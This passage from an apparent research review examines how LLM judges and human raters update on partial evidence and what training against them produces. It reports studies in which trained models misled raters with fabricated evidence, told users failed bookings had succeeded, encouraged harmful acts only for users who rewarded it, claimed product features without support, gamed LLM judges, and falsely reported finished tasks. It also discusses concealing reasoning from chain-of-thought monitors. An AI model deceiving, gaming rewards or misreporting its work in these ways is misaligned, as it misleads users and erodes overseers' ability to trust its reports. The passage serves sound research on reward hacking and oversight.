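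The models' written answers suggest where the early mistakes came from. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior odds, while GPT-4 usually identified Bayes' rule as the method it needed but made mistakes in the algebra. Unlike these models, a judge reading an agent's log gets neither the odds nor a cue to calculate anything.

GPT-5 also gives more coherent probabilities than people do. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked it about combinations of US election results, using 553 profiles that matched human participants. People sometimes rated "A and B" as more likely than A and more likely than B. GPT-5 never did this, though it sometimes rated "A and B" as more likely than one of the two. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always summed to 100%. The study didn't test how GPT-5 updates on new evidence,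 so it doesn't measure conservatism.

A judge can follow Bayes' rule and still reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on its prior. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude estimated probabilities in scenarios that Cao and co-authors had given to people in 2019. In one of the studies, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning the model gave the evidence zero probability under one of the explanations. An infinite likelihood ratio overrides any prior short of certainty. If a judge were this sure that a failure couldn't leave a clean log, it would rule out a failure whenever the log was clean, however many hidden failures the developers had told it to expect.

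The length of an interaction may also affect how well a judge updates. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coherence coefficient to games in which a model must infer what kind of opponent it faces. Updating got worse as the games went on. In early rounds, the beliefs that researchers read from the model's internal states were much closer to Bayes' rule than the beliefs it stated, so a judge's stated suspicion may not reflect everything it has picked up.

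### The martingale test

These methods require knowing the correct update. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that works without this knowledge. The test relies on the law of iterated expectations, as do the results for policy-aware raters. The law implies that a Bayesian's belief after seeing some evidence must, on average, equal the belief they started with.

Suppose a judge reads an agent's summary, gives the work an 80% chance of being correct, and then reads the full log. The log might raise this to 90% four times in five and lower it to 40% the other time. Increases are more common, but the average probability afterwards is still 80%. If the average were 85%, the judge should have given 85% at the start.

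The test goes as follows.

1. Record the belief a model expresses at the start of its reasoning, $b_{\text{prior}}$, as a number between 0 and 1. He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the text and assign the number.
2. Record the belief it expresses afterwards, and subtract to get the change, $\Delta b$.
3. Repeat this for many questions and fit the line $\Delta b = M\,b_{\text{prior}}+\beta_0$.
4. Check whether the slope $M$, the Martingale Score, differs from zero.

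With a score of 0.1 and no average change at 50%, a model that starts at 80% ends at 83% on average, and one that starts at 20% ends at 17%. He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment, because the model moves further in the direction it already leaned. The scores are for a single step of reasoning. If the same slope held for five steps, 80% would become 98%.

The experiments used GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.103 for contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and 0.086 for paper review. Paper review is close to rating, since the model had to accept or reject a scientific paper after reading its abstract, the reviews and the authors' replies.

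Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. The average score was 0.072 with that prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with a prompt to stick to their first view, and the margins of error overlap. The three negative scores all came from the paper-review task with the prompt to stick to a first view, although that prompt was meant to have the opposite effect.

A positive score can also come from sound reasoning. If a model's first answers are too cautious, good reasoning will make them more extreme, moving 70% to 80% or 30% to 20%. For forecasting, He and colleagues counter this explanation with the finding that scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions. They found no such link for paper reviews, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard.

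The score would also miss the error that matters most for a naive rater. Suppose an agent leaves failures out of its logs, and reading a log raises the judge's belief by 10 points whatever it was before. The intercept $\beta_0$ captures the whole rise, and the slope is zero. A Bayesian who knew how the agent wrote its logs would have an average change of zero at every starting belief, so both the intercept and the slope would be zero. Detecting credulity therefore requires checking both numbers, although a judge that never changed its mind would pass both checks.

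### Teaching a model to update

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested updating in a task that doesn't mention probability. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and there are 624 possible users with different preferences. A program that applies Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

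Most models barely improved. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45% to 58%. People who did the task for 48 of the simulated users went from 39% to 47%, so they learned more than most of the models but much less than the evidence allowed. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help, and neither did giving them 30 rounds.

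The researchers then trained three smaller models in two ways. In oracle teaching, the model learned from examples in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. In Bayesian teaching, it learned from the recommendations of the Bayesian program, including the wrong ones. The training did not include hotels or web shopping. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations.

| Model | Training | Flights, after one round | Flights, after five | Hotels | Web shopping |
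|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | oracle | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | oracle | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | oracle | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

A model learns more from the Bayesian program's guesses than from the oracle's correct answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. The guesses always follow from the evidence, so the model can learn the rule that produces them. The oracle's first recommendation is correct, but the user hasn't chosen anything yet, so the model has no evidence from which to infer it.

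The gain transferred only to other tasks about inferring preferences, all of which use unfiltered choices. The teacher program also started with the same prior for every user, so at best it teaches a model to be a good Bayesian with a fixed prior. Nothing in this training would lead a judge to consider why information is missing from an agent's log.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these models to see what the training had changed. Gemma 2 9B agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after oracle teaching. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes' rule requires. Models without this training are often sensitive to order. According to the review *Everything Is Prediction*, language models' predictions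 depend on the order of the examples in a prompt.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated the models' beliefs about the user from their internal states. The Bayesian-taught model's beliefs were closer to the program's, and its recommendations were about as good as those beliefs allowed. The oracle-taught model had learned more about the user than it used in its recommendations. When the researchers copied the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs into it, it improved but still did worse than the Bayesian-taught model. So training can affect a model's beliefs and choices separately, and a judge that gives poor verdicts may have more accurate beliefs than its verdicts suggest.

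This analysis examined the same small models more closely and did not test newer ones. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason at length, would benefit from the same teaching.

### Missing and one-sided evidence

A judge that lacks evidence can be too skeptical as well as too trusting. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges assessed whether a source document supported each of 1,100 claims, with or without access to the document. Their balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.57 to 0.59 without the document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Using a more capable judge didn't make up for the missing document. Without the document, judges rejected 43% of the claims it supported, compared with 15% when they could read it.

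The judges were suspicious of work that came without proof, so the naive rater model describes them poorly. However, they knew what they were supposed to check, whereas a judge reading a log must first notice that something is missing. In training, this suspicion would punish sound work that lacked proof and could lead to overjustification.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were bad at identifying what had been removed from a text, and did worse when less was missing. Putting a marker in each gap improved their performance a lot. The suggested explanation is that a model's attention mechanism works by looking up things in the text, and a gap contains nothing to look up.

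*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in judges of AI-written clinical notes. A panel that checked the proposed errors confirmed 32% of the wrong doses but only 6% of the omissions. An automatic search for a better prompt produced one that tells the judge to go through a list of items, so the judge checks for each thing that should be there instead of searching for gaps. For the CUDA log, the equivalent would be to ask whether the log shows how the installation ended, instead of whether anything went wrong.

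An evaluator can't mark the gaps in a log because it doesn't know where they are, but the logging system might be able to. If software outside the agent's control recorded that a command had discarded its error output, the evaluator would see a note where the log now shows nothing.

A judge that notices a gap must also decide what to conclude from it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) asks models whether something's absence from a record justifies a negative answer or leaves the matter unknown. For example, a name missing from a passenger list shows that the person wasn't on board only if the list is complete. A rater reading a log with gaps needs this skill, but also has to consider what the agent gained by leaving something out. None of the studies described here measures an LLM judge's $p_H$, the probability it assigns to a hidden failure when the agent decided what to log.

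Of these experiments, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) comes closest to including an interested sender. In its games, language models decided over three rounds whether to convict. Large models' beliefs correlated moderately with Bayesian ones but departed from Bayes' rule in predictable ways, even when the prompt told the models to follow it. The large models were good at following other updating rules on request, including one that distorts beliefs in the way de Clippel and Zhang describe. Small models couldn't do this reliably. Developers may therefore be able to tell a large LLM judge how suspicious to be, which would be hard to do with people.

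Judges can also go wrong when they have all the evidence. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave judges claims with evidence on both sides and let them answer "conflicting". For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence included a general refutation and an exception for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. A panel of three judges rejected the claim with an average confidence of 96%.

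On 150 such claims, the panel picked a side 18.7% of the time and four other judges did so 21% to 48% of the time, against their instructions. They picked a side about as often when the evidence was insufficient. Xu took the correct labels from an existing dataset and couldn't confirm them independently, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of the evidence.

In Enke's experiment, a short hint made people neglect the missing numbers much less. The warnings that researchers have given to LLM judges don't mention that someone selected what the judge is reading. He et al. asked for critical thinking in general, Xu's instructions dealt with conflicting evidence, and *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses warnings about specific habits, such as favouring long or confident answers. Enke's task would be easy to give to a language model, with and without the hint, and would give a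 value of $\chi$ to compare with the human one.

### Confident wording, length and labels

An LLM judge's verdict can depend on how an agent presents its work as well as on the work itself. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judges relied heavily on agents' own accounts of what they had done, and that better prompts and more computation reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Labels also affect which responses LLM judges choose. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges preferred responses labelled as human-written to those labelled as written by a language model, and preferred both to responses of unknown origin. GPT-4o favoured responses labelled "expert" even more. It also favoured texts with a recent date. Swapping the dates on two pieces of creative writing changed how often it chose a given piece by 16 percentage points, compared with 4 for Gemini.

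Whether this is a mistake depends on how well the label predicts the quality of the answer. If experts usually write better answers, a Bayesian who hadn't finished checking an answer should give some weight to the word "expert". Confident wording may likewise be a fair sign of correctness in the text that a judge learned from, but it stops being one when an agent learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. The judge's belief is then out of date, like that of a fixed-prior rater.

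Length is harder to justify as evidence, at least when the judge can read the whole answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that when the worse of two responses was made wordier, Qwen 3 4B kept its verdict 74% of the time if it answered immediately and 83% if it reasoned first. Reasoning also helped with every other bias in the study.

That result doesn't hold for all judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges' verdicts on each pair of answers, shown in both orders. Judging without written reasoning always led to fewer extreme disagreements between the two orders, though it sometimes increased the average disagreement.

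Many of these findings come from GPT-4o or earlier models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) has since applied an existing set of bias tests to seven LLM judges, using the same prompts. The tests cover presentation, so a judge could pass them all and still be naive about a silent log.

### Choice noise and errors that aren't noise

If an LLM judge made Boltzmann-rational choices, its verdicts would vary more on close calls than on easy ones. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) finds roughly this. The researchers repeated the same comparisons with four Gemini and Claude judges at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most probable answer. Verdicts still varied, by 0.13% for Claude Haiku and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 40% on close calls. A preference for the first or second answer didn't explain the variation.

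So no single β describes all LLM judges, though each judge might have its own. Setting the temperature to zero also removes most of the noise the theory relies on. If a judge almost never changes its verdict, its verdicts show which log it rates higher but not by how much, as with the perfectly reliable rater in the installation example.

Rerunning a judge doesn't correct errors that it makes every time. The researchers expected 15 rankings of one system above another. Of these, 12 appeared in every rerun of the main judge, but only 8 held for every judge, and two were contradicted by all the judges.

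A single β also implies that log-odds add across comparisons. If a judge prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it should prefer A to C 88% of the time. *Who can we trust?* (2026) shows that LLM judges' probabilities often violate this consistency and even form cycles. If the probabilities were consistent, a ranking that uses them should match one that uses only the winner of each comparison. For the small DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the ranking from winners alone agreed better with human judgements (a correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.33). The sizes of its probabilities were therefore misleading, and a reward model would use those sizes to estimate how much better one answer is than another. Combining several judges averaged out part of the inconsistency.

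Position effects can pass for noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates a judge's consistency over repeated trials from its preference for a position, because a judge can be perfectly consistent and still favour whatever comes first. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adds this preference to the usual choice formula:

$$P(\text{first answer wins})=\sigma\big(\theta_a-\theta_b+c\,(x_a-x_b)+\kappa\big).$$

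Here $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is a feature such as its length, $c$ is the judge's preference for that feature, and $\kappa$ is the judge's preference for the first position.

Suppose answer A is 1 point better than B, the two are equally long, and $\kappa=3$. The judge picks A 98% of the time when A comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. If developers randomise the order and pool the results, A wins 55% of the time, and the program infers a gap of 0.2 instead of 1. The judge is quite predictable once we know the order, but pooling makes it look very noisy. Developers can recover the true gap by calculating the log-odds for each order separately and averaging them.

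The same method doesn't work for length. If we add $c\,x$ to each answer's quality and set $c$ to zero, the formula predicts exactly the same choices, so we can't use comparisons alone to distinguish a judge that favors long answers from a set of answers in which the long ones are better. Correcting for a bias the judge doesn't have can also make the results worse. With a simulated unbiased judge, the corrected model found 79% of the best items, compared with 86% for the ordinary one.

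Training seems to affect whether a model's errors look like Boltzmann noise. When Tsvilodub and colleagues' Bayesian-taught model recommended the wrong flight, it gave an average probability of 52% to the option the Bayesian program ranked second and 17% to the option the program ranked last. The oracle-taught model gave them 48% and 26%. Setting β to 4 in the program's choice rule moved the program slightly closer to the Bayesian-taught model's wrong recommendations and further from the oracle-taught model's.

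Xu found an error that neither noise nor a false belief explains. In a fresh conversation, he asked judges whether the evidence was two-sided. Two of them said yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, compared with fewer than 12% of those on which picking a side was correct. These two judges could recognise conflicting evidence, but their verdicts didn't reflect it. Neither a higher β nor more evidence would help them. Developers could instead ask a judge for its beliefs and calculate the verdict from those. Qiu and colleagues tried this with flight recommendations, and the ones based on the models' stated beliefs were generally better than the ones the models gave directly.

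## Training runs and deployed systems: what optimisation against raters has produced

In training, the work being rated changes in response to the rater's verdicts, unlike the work rated by most of the LLM judges described so far. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, the simulated robot hand that Lang and Forré use as their opening example. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object.

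The raters kept seeing new clips as the robot's behaviour changed, but this didn't reveal that it was hovering rather than grasping, because depth was hard to judge in the picture. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier to estimate. The fix works for both naive and Bayesian raters, since hovering and grasping no longer look the same.

### People judging answers and code

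Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model changed real people's verdicts. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers to each question and argued for its choice. Two reward models scored these arguments in separate runs, one trained on judgements on this kind of task and the other on general user preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

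The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The first group had three minutes and access to the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Raters judged the model's outputs on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing whether each output came from before or after training.

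| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so the rise in false approval doesn't come from a change in which problems the model failed.

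After training, the question-answering model made up more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which led the students to rely more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, yet it passed every test the rater wrote. The students were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

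When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the question-answering reward models were never given the story, so they scored arguments without the text needed to check them. The policy was given only the first few hundred tokens of the story because the program cut off the rest. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

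Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer base model and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the restrictions on the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the original decline also depended on other details of the older set-up.

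This replication casts doubt on whether an ordinary training pipeline would produce models like Wen and colleagues'. It covers one of the three settings and has no human raters, so it doesn't show that people judged those models more accurately than the original paper says.

Wen's team told the critics that they had made the reward model blind on purpose, since people with little time can't check a long article either. That reasonably defends the reward model, but not the shortened stories that the policy saw. Because the model couldn't find out the right answer, every policy open to it had about the same true value, in the terms of Lang and colleagues. Training could therefore only raise the apparent value, and the way to do that was through better rhetoric.

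The programming result has a milder version of the problem. The pipeline cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

### Simulated users who can't see a failed booking

Many developers also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on such votes. They repeatedly updated Llama 3 8B on conversations with users simulated by another language model.

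One of their four settings closely resembles the installation example. A user asks for a ticket, the assistant calls a booking tool, and the tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if it had never tried, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

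The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the settings they tested. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models.

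In another setting, the model advised users tempted by things like drugs or theft, and only some of them rewarded encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage only them, while treating everyone else properly. The users who rewarded encouragement weren't necessarily misinformed, since they could read exactly what the model wrote and liked it.

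The result still matters for pools that mix naive and policy-aware raters, because the 17% threshold for hiding CUDA errors assumes that the agent treats all raters alike. An agent that can identify the naive raters can hide errors from them, however few they are, and log honestly for the rest. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

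### Showing raters what happened next

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changed what the rater sees and kept the rest of the training the same. Its chatbot advises shoppers who can't see a product's features. In ordinary training, a shopper simulated by Llama 3.1 70B rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In hindsight simulation, the shopper rates the conversation only after deciding whether to buy and learning how the purchase turned out, for example whether the television really has 8K resolution.

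The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with help from one of the two trained chatbots. Participants gave one rating after deciding and another after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
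|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A developer with only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot, even though the first left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 measures overestimation in real people unusually directly, because the same participants gave both ratings.

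The theory is that hindsight helps because the chatbot's words can't change the outcome that the rater sees. The simulated outcome can even be somewhat wrong, as long as the simulation doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input. The chatbot then has nothing to gain by distorting them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by the same group, examines these trained models more closely, so its results are further evidence about the same training rather than a replication. The researchers controlled the information Llama 3 8B had about the feature a shopper wanted and recorded how often the model claimed that the product had that feature.

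| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Training seemed to weaken the link between the model's beliefs and its claims more than it damaged the beliefs themselves.

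### Training against LLM judges

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an LLM judge supplied the reward for a policy learning mathematics. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are no better than chance, fell steadily as the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The policy's real accuracy rose and then dropped, and developers without correct answers to compare against couldn't have told when to stop training.

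So a judge's accuracy on existing work is a poor guide to its accuracy later in training. When the policy was trained through debate between two models, the judge's accuracy stayed stable, though peak performance improved only slightly. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also trains debaters to persuade a judge who never sees the source text. It argues that training for persuasion can produce reasoning that generalises better than reasoning trained for correct answers. A judge's partial view seems less dangerous when a second party has seen the missing material and is rewarded for pointing it out.

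*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) is closer to the economists' models, because it rewards a change in belief directly. In one of its games a prosecutor tries to persuade a juror to convict, and in others a seller promotes a house or a nutritionist advises a patient. The reward is

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the receiver's belief at the start, $\mu_3$ is the belief after three rounds, and $r_f$ rewards correct formatting. Training made several misaligned strategies much more common, and receivers who were harder to persuade brought out more of them.

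This fits Kartik and colleagues' model, where the sender exaggerates more when fewer receivers are naive. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a prosecutor gives a more demanding judge better evidence, but he can't lie, whereas a language model can make up evidence. Choosing more sceptical raters may therefore backfire unless something checks the model's claims.

### Keeping the reasoning from the grader

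Developers sometimes narrow raters' view on purpose, even though a partial view causes so much trouble. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* lists keeping automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

Developers read the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. A model planning to hide a failed test may write that plan there. If a grader penalised that reasoning, training could teach the model to stop making such plans, but it could also teach the model to keep making them without writing them down. Developers would then lose their evidence while the problem remained.

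Developers sometimes fail to keep a model's reasoning hidden from graders. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses an incident in which some graders read the reasoning during the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the outside reviewers mostly agreed with its analysis.

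*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives another reason to hide text from a judge. Its policy learned to raise its score by praising its own output. In response, the developers based part of the reward on fixed rules and passed the judge only the marked final prediction, leaving out the preceding reasoning, which contained the self-praise.

Hiding a policy's reasoning from the rater makes some errors harder to detect. In *ContextRL* (2026), a reward model with extra context read the policy's reasoning and flagged responses that reached the right final answer through mistaken reasoning. These made up 8.9% of about 230,000 responses in one round of training, and a grader that checked only final answers would have rewarded them all.

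A developer can recover some of what the grader misses by running a separate monitor that reads the reasoning but does not set the reward. In the installation example, the monitor could estimate what share of silent logs hide a failure, and the developer could give the grader that figure. The figure would lower the score of every silent log equally, so an agent would gain almost nothing by concealing its plans in any one run. This creates much less pressure to conceal plans than grading the reasoning would, though the agent could still gain by concealing them in every run.

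### False reports from finished agents

Current agents still report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by agents from eight model families. In some, the agent admitted that it couldn't do the task. In others, it claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund, when its tool calls showed it had not. The researchers sorted the runs by matching phrases in the closing message and labelled mixed cases ambiguous.

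A detector trained on everything except the closing message ranked a false success above an honest failure about 92% of the time, almost as often as a detector that saw only the closing message. Raters who read the whole run therefore have a good chance of spotting a false report if they use the evidence in it. Some don't, and *OSReward* (2026) describes a computer-use run in which the rater gave more weight to the agent's account of its work than to the screen, where a required command had never appeared.

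The study also notes that under a reward for task success alone, both endings count as the same failure, so even a perfect rater gives an agent no reason to be honest. This reward is the $r=0$ case of the installation example.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) had recent models write code to control a robot and then report whether they had succeeded. Each system made 75 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly reported 54 of its 55 successes and 14 of its 20 failures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 correctly reported 36 of its 37 successes but only 14 of its 38 failures, and another system based on Opus correctly reported 12 of its 41 failures.

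The agents overclaimed far more often than they underclaimed, although some of the missing reports come from runs that hit a time or budget limit before the agent could give one. The agents also had to judge their success from camera images and sensor readings, so an agent could have mistakenly thought that the robot was holding the object, as the raters of the 2017 robot hand did.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found a clear mismatch between what agents did and what they reported, and offers two explanations. One is Lang and colleagues' account, in which evaluators can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished. The other is that training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then never have separated "do the task" from "report the task done", and the difference would have appeared only when real tasks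 took more effort.

The second explanation doesn't require a mistaken rater, because a policy-aware Bayesian who saw every step would have given the same rewards. False reports from finished agents are therefore weak evidence about the people or models that trained them, unless we also know what happened during training.

### What approval rates reveal about raters

Rising false approval doesn't prove that raters are naive. If a model is right 80% of the time, a perfectly calibrated rater who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones would approve all of them, including the wrong ones.

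The overall error rate is more informative. A rater with calibrated beliefs who picks the likelier of two verdicts can't be wrong more than half the time on average. Random noise in the choice moves the error rate towards 50% but not beyond it. In Wen and colleagues' task-specific setting, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time. With 250 independent verdicts, random guessing would produce an error rate that high less than 1% of the time. At least in this setting, raters probably held false beliefs about the answers they were judging.

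The results in the other two settings are easier to explain without assuming that raters held false beliefs. With the general reward model, the error rate ended at 48.2%, which fits a rater who correctly believed that about half the answers were right but couldn't tell which. In programming, the trained model's code was harder to read. A Boltzmann-rational rater whose choices become noisier on unreadable code would approve more wrong programs without believing anything false. The approval rate for wrong programs could rise to half this way, and the observed rate was 47.9%.

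Even the 58.5% doesn't distinguish a naive rater from a Bayesian with outdated expectations. A rater who had learned from earlier models that a detailed quotation usually means a correct answer would make the same mistake as one who never considered that a model might invent a quotation. These raters also couldn't have been policy-aware, because the researchers didn't tell them which model had written what.

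The study asked raters how confident they were, but its payments make the answers hard to use. Programmers who claimed certainty earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. Those who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and those who answered "unsure" always earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would therefore expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by truthfully answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence figures aren't true probabilities.

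### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The shopping assistant would make a good test, because its claims are simple and researchers know what information it had. Suppose the three situations in the *Machine Bullshit* experiment are equally common. Before training, when the assistant claimed that a product had the feature, its information supported the claim 73% of the time $(87.5/(87.5+20.9+11.8))$. After training the figure was 39%. The different raters should then give these probabilities that a claim has support:

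| Rater | Claim by the original model | Claim by the trained model | Claim by the trained model, after seeing its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian with expectations from the original model | 73% | 73% | 39% |
| Policy-aware Bayesian | 73% | 39% | 39% |
| Halfway between naive and policy-aware | 86% | 70% | 70% |

An outdated Bayesian and a half-naive rater give almost the same answer in the middle column, so that column alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Their answers differ on the original model's claims, and again once they have seen the trained model's record. Raters would therefore judge claims from both versions in separate, clearly labelled batches.

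Researchers could randomly assign raters to four groups. The first would learn nothing about the trained assistant. The second would learn that its training rewarded how satisfied shoppers were before they saw the product, and the third that it can claim features it has no information about. The fourth would see its record, in which 39% of past claims were supported. If beliefs changed only in the fourth group, people could use a failure rate but couldn't work out from the assistant's incentives that they should allow for one. If the warning about unsupported claims worked nearly as well as the record, the main problem would be inattention, as it was for many people in Enke's experiment.

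Raters would state a probability for each claim and be paid under a rule that rewards honesty, such as a payment that falls with the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth. They would separately give an approval or preference. Comparing their stated probabilities with these verdicts would show how much of a bad verdict came from the belief and how much from noise in the choice. If stated beliefs have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups with 80% power takes about 140 people per group.

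The batches should also include an assistant that makes only supported claims. If a warning leads people to reject this assistant's true statements, it has made them too suspicious instead of too credulous, and training on their verdicts could produce overjustification.

In the last step, the researchers would train a separate copy of the original model on each group's preferences, then measure both shoppers' ratings and true utility. *RLHS* used 10,000 training comparisons, so four groups would need 40,000, which 800 people could provide by making 50 each. The study would be large, though the models are small.

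The experiment would need more than one round of training, because a record goes out of date once the model changes. Half of the fourth group could keep the original record while the other half received a new one after every round. If outdated expectations are the main problem, false claims should become more common again in the first half and stay rarer in the second. If false claims return at the same rate in both halves, the raters' problem wasn't a lack of up-to-date information about the policy.
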